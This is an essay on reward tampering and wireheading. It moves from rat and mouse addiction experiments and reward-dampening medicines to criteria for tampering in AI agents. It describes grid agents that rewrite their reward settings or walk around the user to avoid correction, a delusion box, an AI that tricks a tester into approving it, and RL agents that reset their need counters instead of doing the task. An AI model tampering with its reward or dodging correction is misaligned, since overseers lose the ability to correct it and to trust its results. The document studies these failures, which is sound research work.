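Rats chose saccharin-sweetened water over cocaine, even though cocaine raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens far more. A theory that equates the dopamine surge with the value of the reward predicts the opposite choice. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweetness may work through the brain's own opioids, or that cocaine's unpleasant effects may make it less attractive. Consistent with the second explanation, rats new to cocaine hesitated for about 48 seconds before pressing the cocaine lever, compared with 6 for the saccharin lever. But rats with a long history of cocaine hesitated much less and still chose saccharin.

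The rats were choosing between saccharin, which imitates the taste of food but has no calories, and cocaine, which raises dopamine in the brain. They were neither hungry nor thirsty, so their choice doesn't show that they preferred a healthy reward to a false one or were looking after their bodies. The missing calories don't explain the choice either, because rats in a separate group preferred sugar to cocaine just as strongly.

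Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues pooled five years of these experiments in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) and found that 16 of 184 rats, or 8.7%, preferred cocaine. Even among the heaviest past users, the share stayed below 15%. The researchers made three of the cocaine-preferring rats hungry and offered them sugar instead of saccharin, but they still chose the drug. Three rats is a very small sample, but this is the closest the choice experiments come to showing compulsion, because the rats passed up food they needed.

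Rats' preference for sweetness over cocaine depends on how much work the sweet reward requires. Cantin and colleagues increased the number of lever presses needed for saccharin while keeping a dose of cocaine at two presses. The average rat became indifferent when saccharin required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. At sixteen times, 10 of the 11 rats that had preferred saccharin switched to cocaine. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* describes later experiments in which changes in dose, required work or delay moved rats towards the drug, and concludes that both sides of the debate are probably right. Rats have a strong taste for other rewards, but experimenters can overcome it by changing these conditions.

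### Wanting and liking

In another experiment, Cantin and colleagues required more presses for each successive reward and recorded when the rats gave up. The results seem contradictory, because the rats worked twice as hard for cocaine as for saccharin but then preferred saccharin when they could choose between the two.

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking seems to fit this case well. Wanting is the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They judge liking in rats by facial reactions, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve without help, yet they show the normal pleased reactions to sugar. Berridge and Robinson conclude that dopamine drives wanting far more than liking. In their theory of addiction,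 repeated drug use increases wanting while liking stays the same or fades.

A control experiment suggests that Cantin's rats worked harder for cocaine because it is a stimulant, not because they wanted it more than saccharin. When the researchers imposed a ten-minute wait after every reward, the rats worked no harder for cocaine than for saccharin. Without the wait, cocaine had been building up in the rats and making them press more. Lenoir and colleagues call the rats' preference "liking" and their willingness to work "wanting", but Berridge and Robinson use the words differently. Choosing and working are both things a rat does to get a reward, and neither shows whether it enjoys the reward once it has it.

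The distinction matters more for the laser mice. Their pressing shows that dopamine can make a mouse want stimulation badly enough to accept pain, but it can't show that the mouse feels any pleasure. If Berridge and Robinson are right, an animal with direct control over its dopamine might be compelled to press and get very little enjoyment from it, contrary to the common picture of a blissful wireheader.

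### Drugs or company

Social contact competes with drugs even more strongly than sugar does. In 2018, Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues let rats choose between a drug, either methamphetamine or heroin, and time with another rat. The review *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes the procedure. The rats first lived in pairs, and then one rat from each pair learned to press one lever for the drug and another for access to its partner. The rats overwhelmingly chose the partner, including those that scored high on laboratory tests for addiction.

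The group later repeated the experiment with cocaine. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the researchers considerably delayed the meeting or attached a punishment to it. Whether company protects against drug use also depends on the companions. Another review, *Friend of the Devil*, cites experiments in which rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

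Social contact and drugs may also compete for the same neurons. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that certain neurons became active when rats met young rats, and that activating those neurons with a laser was rewarding enough to support self-stimulation. The reward system apparently responds in much the same way to a companion as to laser stimulation with no companion present.

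### How many animals become compulsive?

Véronique Deroche-Gamonet, David Belin and Pier Vincenzo Piazza proposed a broader test in 2004, modelled on how psychiatrists diagnose addiction. After rats had taken cocaine for about three months, the researchers measured whether each rat kept trying to get the drug when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it continued when the drug came with a shock. A rat met a criterion if it scored in roughly the top third on that measure, and about 17% of the rats met all three.

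Cantin and colleagues object that this method makes addiction rare by definition. If only the top third can meet each criterion, no more than a third of the rats can meet all three, however much cocaine they take. They are right about the percentage, but it still shows that the three kinds of behaviour tend to occur in the same animals. If the three measures were unrelated, only one rat in 27, or about 4%, would be in the top third on all of them, and the actual share was four times that.

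Cantin and colleagues correctly say that their choice test sets no such limit, since in principle every rat could prefer cocaine. But the result depends on which alternative is offered and how much work the rats must do to get it. About 9% of their rats chose cocaine when the alternative took the usual amount of work, and nearly all of a smaller group did when it took sixteen times as much.

| Experiment | Reward | Sign of compulsion | Share of animals |
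|---|---|---|---|
| Pascoli and colleagues | Laser stimulation | Persisted under shock | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Cocaine | Persisted under shock | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Sugar water | Persisted under shock | 0 of 13 |
| Li and colleagues | Cocaine, normal mice | Persisted under shock | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Li and colleagues | Cocaine without its serotonin effect | Persisted under shock | 14 of 25 (56%) |
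| Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza | Cocaine | Met all three criteria | About 17% |
| Cantin and colleagues | Cocaine or saccharin | Preferred cocaine | 16 of 184 (9%) |
| Venniro and colleagues, later study | Cocaine or company | Chose cocaine over prompt, unpunished company | None |

Researchers often remark that the figures for cocaine in animals resemble those in people, and Cantin and colleagues cite surveys in which 12–16% of people who had tried cocaine became addicted. The match is partly luck, because a stronger shock or an alternative that was easier to get would change the animal figures, and the surveys include people who had tried the drug only a few times. The experiments show more firmly that, among animals with nearly the same history, some can become compulsive users while others keep control.

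### Use without compulsion

The strongest human evidence that heavy use need not be compulsive comes from American soldiers in Vietnam. Lee Robins and colleagues followed men who had used heroin regularly there, some of whom had become physically dependent. About 90% gave it up when they came home and did not go back to it, according to Cantin and colleagues. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and easy to find, and soldiers said it made life in service bearable. At home it was harder to get and they had less need of it. This shows that people can be physically dependent on a drug without using it compulsively, though it doesn't prove that the soldiers could have stopped while they were in Vietnam.

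People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and may need to take medicines for years that replace or imitate the missing dopamine. Cantin and colleagues estimate that under 10% of these patients come to take the medicines compulsively, despite severe side effects. For the others, raising dopamine chemically restores a function that the disease has damaged.

Mice can learn to raise their own dopamine without a drug or a laser. Conrad Foo and colleagues reported in 2021 that dopamine in the cortex of mice rises in spontaneous impulses, about one every minute or two. When they rewarded mice for each impulse, the mice learned to produce impulses more often. The effect went away when the reward stopped. Unlike the laser mice, these mice apparently didn't go on raising their dopamine for its own sake. Their impulses may have been too small to be rewarding, or in the wrong place, since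 the laser acts on neurons that also supply the nucleus accumbens. Still, the experiment shows that an animal can influence part of its reward system and use that influence to get another reward.

In 2011, Christian Müller and Gunter Schumann similarly argued that most people who use psychoactive drugs are not addicted and use them as instruments. In their account, a person first takes a drug to change their mental state, then uses the new state to do something better than they otherwise could. For instance, a driver drinks coffee to stay awake on a night journey, and a shy guest drinks wine to talk to strangers. The drug is a means to the reward that matters, which is the safe arrival or the new acquaintance.

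This describes much ordinary drug use better than theories of addiction do. But users are not always good judges of whether a drug does what they take it for. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may feel sharper mainly because the first cup ends a mild withdrawal, and wine can make people feel charming without making them more charming. People in the early stages of addiction also have reasons for each drink, often the same reasons other drinkers have. To tell ordinary use from early addiction, someone would have to measure the result the user says they want, such as how well a driver drives, separately from how the user feels about it. Even then, the answer can change, because a drug may help less as the body adapts.

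### Medicines that make reward weaker

In all these cases the animal or person makes reward stronger, or at least easier to get. Some people deliberately make a reward weaker, for example by taking naltrexone, a medicine for alcohol and opioid addiction that blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Alcohol releases the brain's own opioids, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking, so blocking the receptors makes a drink less rewarding.

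Some patients take a naltrexone tablet only when they are about to drink, so that each drink is less rewarding than they expected and the next one is less appealing. In trials, naltrexone reduces heavy drinking, but the average benefit is modest.

The newer candidates are medicines for diabetes and obesity. They imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that reduces appetite. Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a small trial of one of them, semaglutide, in 2025. For nine weeks, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment received a weekly injection of either semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide drank less when the researchers offered them alcohol in the laboratory. They also reported less craving and fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. A trial this small and short can't show whether the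 effect lasts.

No medicine is approved for cocaine addiction, and the recent evidence is from animals. In *Tirzepatide attenuates mesolimbic cocaine-evoked dopamine levels*, Edvardsson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested tirzepatide, a drug that imitates GLP-1 and a related gut hormone. Rats on the drug gave themselves less cocaine, did not work as hard for it, and were less inclined to start seeking it again after a period without it. In mice, the drug reduced the rise in dopamine that cocaine causes in the nucleus accumbens. The researchers found no sign that the animals were ill or generally sluggish. But normal movement doesn't rule out a loss of interest in rewards in general, and all the animals were male.

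Someone who takes naltrexone or semaglutide to drink less alcohol is using a chemical to act on their own reward channel, just as a cocaine user is. Tampering can't be defined as pushing the reward signal up, because that would exclude these patients and anyone else who turns a reward down, even when that does harm. A drug that removed the reward from drinking water would be dangerous to a thirsty mouse, because it would block a signal that the mouse's body needs. Tirzepatide can improve the health of a person with obesity, but the same loss of appetite could seriously harm someone who is already underweight.

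Patients on naltrexone, like Gruber and Koszegi's smokers, may want different things at different times. Someone may take the tablet on Monday because they want to drink less and skip it on Friday because they want to enjoy their wine. Both are deliberate decisions about how rewarding alcohol will be. Calling the first self-regulation and the second a lapse means giving more weight to what the person wanted on Monday, or to their health.

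## Criteria for calling an act on the reward channel tampering

A doctor who calls taking a naltrexone tablet self-regulation and missing one a lapse is judging both by some standard. For a machine, the obvious standard is what its designers wanted the reward to do. Evolved rewards have no designer, but natural selection may have given them a function that could serve as the standard. Other proposals use what the agent values when it acts or what it endorses on reflection. Stuart Armstrong doubts that any of these is the correct standard until someone specifies what the reward is for.

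### What the designer intended

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the implemented reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. The designers rely on certain conditions to keep the two aligned, such as the agent leaving the program's source code alone and not interfering with the people who correct it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

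Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two squares hold the settings of the reward function, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and a setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. At the start the settings are wrong, so a rock in the goal area earns +1 and a diamond −1. Another square represents the user, and stepping on it corrects both settings. The designers require the agent not to walk around the user or step on the settings squares.

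Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. An agent that lets the user correct it can earn 1 per step, for the diamond. If it dodges the user, it can earn 2 per step for the rocks, and if it changes both settings to +1, it can earn 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans well will therefore change the settings and collect everything. Dodging the user also counts as tampering, even though the agent alters nothing.

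An agent can also tamper with the information that the reward function receives. It does this if it changes the relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task by more than the designers allowed for. A robot that turns its head also changes this relationship, but within the normal range. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and it gets the most reward by filling its view with them before visiting the goal area. Everitt and colleagues refer to features that matter for the task because a camera with a photograph in front of it still correctly records what is in front of it.

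Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applies this distinction to a program with a homeostatic reward. The program has three needs, each starting at 0.5, and its drive is the sum of their squares, initially 0.75. It can reduce a need by making progress, for instance by picking up a key, but it also has an action that sets all three need counters to zero. Taking this action at the start gives a reward of 0.75. Metoyer classes it as tampering with the input because it changes only the need state, which is the input to the reward function, and not the function itself.

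The standard mathematical description of a learning problem, the Markov decision process, doesn't capture any of this. It lists the possible states, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The squares with the settings are like any others in this description, so an agent that steps on them and then collects everything has found the best policy. Everitt and colleagues conclude that tampering with the reward function can't be identified in a standard decision process. To identify it, somebody has to specify which squares represent the reward function and which conditions the designers were relying on.

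The main objection is that mice and people have no designers. Everitt and colleagues include brain electrodes and pleasurable drugs among their examples, but nobody specified the conditions under which a rat's reward system should operate. Even in machines, an act can violate the designer's conditions and still serve the designer's purpose. Suppose a delivery robot detects that a faulty sensor is missing half its deliveries, and recalibrates the sensor without permission. The robot has broken a condition, but its reward is now closer to the intended one.

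Designers still have a good reason to adopt a rule that forbids this, since they can't check every change, and a robot that corrects its own reward whenever it sees fit is only as safe as its judgement. But this reasoning treats tampering as a breach of procedure, so it can't be applied to animals, which have no such procedure.

### What the reward was selected for

For animals, natural selection can take the designer's place. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe two searches, one inside the other. During its life, an agent searches for behaviour that brings in reward. Over many lives, evolution searches for the reward function that produces the fittest agents:

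best reward function = the one that gives the highest average fitness, over the environments the agents may face

This reward function does not have to reward fitness directly. In one of their experiments, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as it opened the box. Fitness was the number of meals eaten. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and in one condition no food was available for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps.

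The best reward function in that condition rewarded the agent for eating. It also penalized a hungry agent less when a box had just been opened (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they were ready when the food came, and they ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating. Some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents ate less as a result.

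The experiment suggests judging a reward with no immediate use by what it contributes over a lifetime, across the sort of environments in which it evolved. An animal that explores when it could be eating is not necessarily abusing its reward system, because the system may have evolved partly to encourage exploration.

Philosophers have a similar account of biological function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in "Functions as Selected Effects" (1991), hold that a trait's function is the effect it had in an animal's ancestors that explains why the trait survived. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because only pumping helped the ancestors live. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. By the same reasoning, an act is tampering if it drives the reward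 signal in a way that stops the signal from doing what it was selected to do.

Letting selection fix the target fills a gap in the homeostatic theory, which has no criterion for whether a variable is worth holding steady. Under this criterion, a rat that keeps its dopamine level at a setpoint raised by cocaine is not regulating toward a valid target, however steady it keeps the level, because selection did not fix that setpoint.

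But selection doesn't always settle what a signal is for. Frogs snap at flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past them. Millikan thinks the signal in the frog's brain is about food, so the pellet produces an error. Neander thinks it is about something small, dark and moving, so the frog's visual system has worked correctly even though the frog gets no food. Saccharin raises the same question, because it produces an error if the function of sweet taste is to indicate energy, but not if it is to indicate sweetness. Singh and colleagues note that animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs. This suggests that taste is rewarding in itself, but doesn't show what the reward evolved for.

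The more serious objection is that natural selection does not optimize for the individual's well-being. Sexual pleasure presumably evolved because it led to offspring. Couples who use contraception deliberately separate the pleasure from reproduction, but few people would say that they are wireheading. A strong appetite probably helped people survive famines, so a medicine that weakens it in someone with obesity works against the appetite's evolved function while improving that person's health.

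Someone who favours the evolutionary criterion can answer that the relevant function is a more immediate one, such as keeping the body's energy in balance. This gives better results, but many steps connect eating to having grandchildren, and selection acted on all of them. Choosing energy balance over offspring seems to depend on a prior view of what is good for the person. The criterion adds little for machines. Singh and colleagues defined fitness in terms of meals, so the function of their best reward signal was whatever they intended.

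### What the agent values now

Jürgen Schmidhuber met the problem while designing the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goals. His solution was to allow a rewrite only if the program can first prove it useful by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues generalise this to agents that judge the future by the reward function they have today:

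ordinary agent: later reward = later state, scored by the reward function in force later

current-reward agent: later reward = later state, scored by the reward function in force now

An ordinary agent gains by replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls such agents "hedonistic". A current-reward agent gains nothing from the replacement, because it scores the resulting world with its present reward function, and the replacement does not make that world any better. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proves that an agent will not change its goals if it modifies itself only in ways that count as improvements by its present standard.

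By this criterion, an act on the reward channel is tampering if it changes the agent's later reward without making things better by the standard the agent has when it acts. The criterion can be applied without reference to a designer or an evolutionary history. It also explains why someone might refuse a pill that would make them content with anything. They care about their children and their work now, and the pill would do nothing for either.

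The two kinds of current-reward agent treat correction very differently. In the grid, both start out valuing rocks. One kind takes into account that its later choices will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It predicts that passing the user would make it start collecting diamonds, which its present function scores at −1 each, so it walks around the user to protect that function. The other kind plans as if its present function will guide all its later choices. It therefore expects the user's square to make no difference and has no reason to avoid it. When it passes the user on its way to the rocks, its reward function changes and it starts collecting diamonds instead.

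| Agent | How it scores later states | What it does in the grid | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | By the later reward function | Changes both settings to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward, protective | By its present function, allowing for later changes in its choices | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Current-reward, indifferent | By its present function, ignoring later changes in its choices | Passes the user without resisting | Diamonds |
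| Direct learner | By its best guess at the intended reward | Goes to the user first | Diamonds |

The drawback of indifference is that the agent won't go out of its way to be corrected either. The direct learner in the last row will seek correction, because it treats the user's correction as evidence about what it should be doing. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong interest in such evidence could also interrogate its user by force.

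The protective agent does nothing wrong by its own present standard, but it breaks one of the designers' conditions when it walks around the user. Two of the proposed criteria therefore classify the same act in opposite ways. This disagreement can also arise outside machines. Suppose an agent in the cocaine model could foresee its setpoint rising from 100 to 200. By its present standard, holding the drug's effect at 200 would mean a drive of (200 − 100)², or 10,000, so a protective agent would ration its cocaine. Once the setpoint had reached 200, returning the effect to 100 would also mean a drive of 10,000, so the same agent would refuse a treatment that lowered its setpoint. Judging acts by the agent's present standard favors whatever standard is already in place, even if a drug produced it.

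#### Valuing the world or the evidence

A present standard also gives no protection if it is about the signal itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. A reinforcement learner's reward arrives with its observations, so it will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will start at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

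Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine's rule would not stop this agent from using the box. The agent doesn't need to change its goals, because its present goal is a high number and the box supplies one. A goal-seeking agent would also use the box if its observations define its goal. Of the four agents they consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it can learn nothing from observations it has written itself.

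The remedy is to base the standard on the state of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares two chess programs, one that values what its sensor reports and one that values the position on the board. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each program wins 60% of its games, for an average of 0.2. If a program rewires its sensor and neglects the game, the sensor reports 1 while the board shows a loss. Rewiring therefore gains the program that values reports 0.8 on average and loses the other 1.2. Everitt and Hutter point out the resemblance to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies delightful delusions. Only the program that values reports would enter it.

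A standard about the world is hard to write down, so Everitt and Hutter let their agent learn one from its rewards but restrict its actions. For each outcome, the agent forecasts both the reward it will observe and the reward the outcome should receive, given the agent's beliefs about its task. It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree. If it thinks a position has an even chance of being a win, but is certain that a rewired sensor will report a win, the forecasts disagree and it may not rewire the sensor. This rules out wireheading without a list of forbidden acts. How to give an agent a sound second forecast remains an open question.

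#### Why a planner may not want its reward

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that agents which learn from reward often end up valuing things other than reward. He considers agents that plan using a learned model of the world and a learned sense of what is desirable. The reward signal trains the agent's desires, but the agent plans according to the desires it already has, which are mostly for things like candy and friendship.

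Suppose a child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Because candy already predicts it accurately, there is no prediction error to make the brain signals themselves desirable. Byrnes compares this to the blocking effect in rats. A person can therefore understand exactly how an electrode would produce reward without wanting one. Byrnes suspects that almost everyone wants more reward, all else being equal, but wants other things too.

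This helps the present-standard criterion considerably, because even an agent trained entirely by reward can have a standard by which tampering is worthless. But this protection depends on the agent not having tried tampering. A first dose of cocaine or a first burst of brain stimulation is a large, unpredicted reward, and the resulting prediction error can make the drug or the electrode desirable. Someone who didn't want the drug before trying it may want it afterward, and the criterion's standard then includes that new desire.

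### What the agent endorses

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to decide between a person's desires. People have wishes about which of their desires should move them to act, and Frankfurt calls these wishes second-order volitions. Someone trying to work, for instance, may want to be moved by the desire to concentrate rather than the desire to go for a walk.

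Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it, always without success. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers which of his desires should move him. The third is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to strengthen his desire for the drug if it began to fade.

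Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, but his distinction also suggests a criterion for tampering. An agent's act on its own reward channel is self-regulation if the agent wants to be moved by the resulting desires, and tampering if it doesn't. This fits the naltrexone patient well, since he takes a tablet on Monday to weaken a desire he doesn't want to act on, and skips it on Friday because of that same desire. The criterion also allows that when two people take the same drug for the same effect, one may be self-regulating and the other tampering, which seems right for many ordinary uses of alcohol and coffee.

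This criterion can't classify any of the experiments on rats and mice, because Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals that have desires, and all very young children, as wantons. Those experiments include the ones with electrodes in rats' brains, which gave wireheading its name.

When applied to people, the criterion has difficulty with the willing addict, who acts directly on his reward channel and approves of the result. It classes him as regulating himself even if the drug is killing him. This would not trouble Frankfurt, who never claims that second-order volitions are wise and says that a person may form them capriciously and on almost any basis. But it is a problem for a criterion of tampering, because the drug may have produced the approval.

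Counting only approval that the person gave before the act would exclude the approval of an addict whose enthusiasm began with the drug. It would also exclude the approval of a patient who is too depressed to care about getting better, takes an antidepressant at his family's urging, and is glad of it three months later. But it seems wrong to call his treatment tampering.

Critics also ask why second-order wishes should be decisive, when a person could have wishes about those wishes, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson argues that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, with no special authority. He relies instead on the difference between wanting something and judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face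 with the racquet but see no value in doing it. Judgements of value are a better guide than approval alone, because a person can give reasons for them and can be wrong about them. The willing addict's approval therefore doesn't settle the matter, since other people can argue that he is mistaken about what is good for him.

### Whether there is a line to find

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Armstrong describes an AI that is rewarded when a human tester presses a button to approve its behaviour. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's owners just want the button pressed so that he will leave, the AI has done what they wanted. The software and its behaviour are identical in both cases, so examining them could not reveal which case is wireheading.

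We can call an act on the reward channel tampering only if we have a goal to compare it with. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that tampering can't be identified in a standard decision process. Armstrong goes further and denies that wireheading is a natural category.

Armstrong thinks the word "wireheading" is useful once someone has named the goal. *Defining AI wireheading* defines it as the takeover of a narrow measurement channel, where "narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. In his example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure would be wireheading if it built small pressurised domes around the world's barometers, but not if it built one dome around the planet, since the pressure really would be higher. The domes could be any size between these extremes, and Armstrong accepts that some cases will have no clear answer.

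On Armstrong's view, an addict could make his drug use count as self-regulation by declaring that his goal is a high level of dopamine. This seems to let people excuse anything, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone can reply that high dopamine is a poor goal and explain why. The two would then be arguing about what is good for the addict, which is what they disagreed about from the start. Some goals are also much harder to defend than others. For example, a rat that starves beside a stimulation lever has failed by almost any goal one could sensibly attribute to its appetite.

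Armstrong seems to be right that we need a target to judge whether an act is tampering. On this reading, the other criteria are proposals about who or what should choose that target: the designers, natural selection, the agent as it is now, or the agent on reflection. Once the target is chosen, whether an act serves it is a question of fact.

### Five cases compared

The table applies each criterion to the same five acts. The agents in the first four are people, so that the endorsement criterion can be applied: a hungry person eats; a hungry dieter drinks a saccharin-sweetened soda to dull the hunger; a cocaine user whose setpoint has risen takes more to reach it; and a patient takes naltrexone before an evening out. In the fifth, Metoyer's program sets its own needs to zero.

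| Act | Designer's intention | Evolved function | Present standard | Endorsement | Once someone names a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating when hungry | No designer | Regulation | Regulation | Regulation | Energy balance: regulation |
| Zero-calorie sweetener | No designer | Tampering, if sweet taste is there to report energy | Regulation, if the dieter values weight loss more than energy | Regulation | Weight loss: regulation. Energy supply: tampering |
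| Cocaine at a raised setpoint | No designer | Tampering | Regulation by the raised setpoint | Regulation if willing, tampering if unwilling | Steady dopamine: regulation. Health: tampering |
| Medicine that cuts craving | No designer | Unclear | Tampering by the craving, regulation by the wish to drink less | Regulation | Less drinking: regulation. Enjoyment of wine: tampering |
| Program that zeroes its needs | Tampering | No evolved function | Regulation if it values low counters, tampering if it values the task | No verdict | Low counters: regulation. Finished task: tampering |

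Eating causes no disagreement because it restores the person's energy, reduces the drive and satisfies the wish to eat. It hardly matters which of these one takes as the target.

Sweetness evolved to signal calories, but a dieter who drinks artificially sweetened soda is trying to avoid them. The dieter knows that the soda has no calories and chose it for that reason. A rat drinking saccharin solution gets much the same signal from its tongue, but it drinks because the solution tastes like food. If tampering meant giving the brain a biased estimate of what it is about to receive, both would be tampering. That seems too harsh on the dieter, who is using a false signal to make a sensible plan easier to follow.

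The criteria give different results for cocaine because they refer to different times. Evolved function refers to the user's ancestors, who had no purified cocaine, while the present standard refers to a setpoint that the drug has already moved. If asked before the first dose, the user might well have given the answer that follows from evolved function. The present standard is therefore least reliable when an act on the reward channel has changed it.

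A person can have more than one present standard. The patient taking naltrexone wants to enjoy his wine and also wants to drink less. A criterion based on present standards cannot rank these two wants, but one based on endorsement can, which is the best argument for using endorsement. Evolved function helps little here, because naltrexone mutes the response to alcohol, which human reward systems probably did not evolve to encourage, but may also mute the response to a good meal.

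The program should be the easiest case to judge, because its designer can be asked what the needs were for. Metoyer intended them to guide the program through its task, and most of the agents that could zero their needs failed the task. But the training reward includes the task as well as the needs, so a program that zeroed its counters once and then finished the task would score well. It would still be tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it would have changed its reward function's inputs in a way that the needs were never meant to change. A designer who cared only about the finished task might reasonably not mind.

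## Experiments with artificial agents that can set their own reward

Metoyer's program could lower its needs either by working on its task or by setting those needs to zero. Giving up the task never brought more reward than doing it, yet nearly all the agents that could reset their needs failed the task. Language models that grade themselves, or learn from their own confidence, also drift away from the task, but in their case drifting increases the reward.

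### Agents that could reset their needs

Metoyer used two small puzzle worlds. In DoorKey, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares. It gets a reward of almost 1 for finishing, or somewhat less if it is slow, and no reward for failing.

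The three needs are to explore, to grasp and to open. Each grows a little at every step, up to a limit of 1. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key clears the need to grasp, and opening the door clears the need to open. The reward is the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

In DoorKey, agents that learned from the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20. The needs work as hints by rewarding the agent for picking up the key, which an agent that starts by moving at random often comes across, even though it rarely reaches the goal.

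Metoyer then changed an action that had done nothing so that it reset all three needs to zero. Each run trained a new agent for two million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes towards the end of the run. Some runs used normalisation, a common option that rescales the learning signals within each small batch of experience.

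| World | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey runs, agents solved 71 of 80 without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. The nine failures without the reset all came from one setting, and in all nine the agent kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. This is reward gaming, not tampering, and it was also a poor strategy. In other runs, where the needs grew twice as fast, agents that did this lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode because their other two needs stayed near the maximum.

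With normalisation on, agents that could reset their needs signal did worse than agents that had no needs signal and learned from the task reward alone, solving 1 run compared with 11. Neither group solved any runs with normalisation off, so that comparison is uninformative.

### Why giving up the task did not pay

Resetting the needs did not earn the agent more reward than solving the puzzle, so higher reward does not explain the behavior. The agent loses reward whenever its drive rises, by the same amount as the rise, so its rewards from the needs can never add up to more than the starting drive, 0.75. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent resets them every 16 steps. Between resets each need climbs to 0.1, and the agent loses 0.03 in all. The next reset only returns that 0.03, so the agent makes a net gain only on the first reset.

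A typical DoorKey puzzle takes 17 steps to solve. An agent that resets its needs on the first step earns 0.75, and if it then goes straight to the goal, it earns a task reward of 0.97. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the task reward is worth about 0.82 at the start. After a small deduction for needs that grow back on the way, the total is roughly 1.55, about twice what any agent can earn without solving the puzzle.

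Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each world. Wherever agents had been able to reset their needs, some route to the solution gave a total of at least 1.46, and the best routes Metoyer found reset the needs once or twice. On a smaller grid, without the need to explore, Metoyer could work out the best policy exactly. There, the option to reset added only 0.012 to the total at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. The gain is small because the key and the door soon clear the same needs anyway.

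The best policy under this reward therefore tampers a little and still does the task, so the failure comes from the learner. Metoyer's calculations, made after the experiments, assume that the agent can see the whole grid. But the agents' limited view can't explain the failure, because agents with the same view solved the same puzzles when they had no reset. An agent with the reset could have behaved exactly as those agents did and earned more than 0.75.

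### What the agents learned instead

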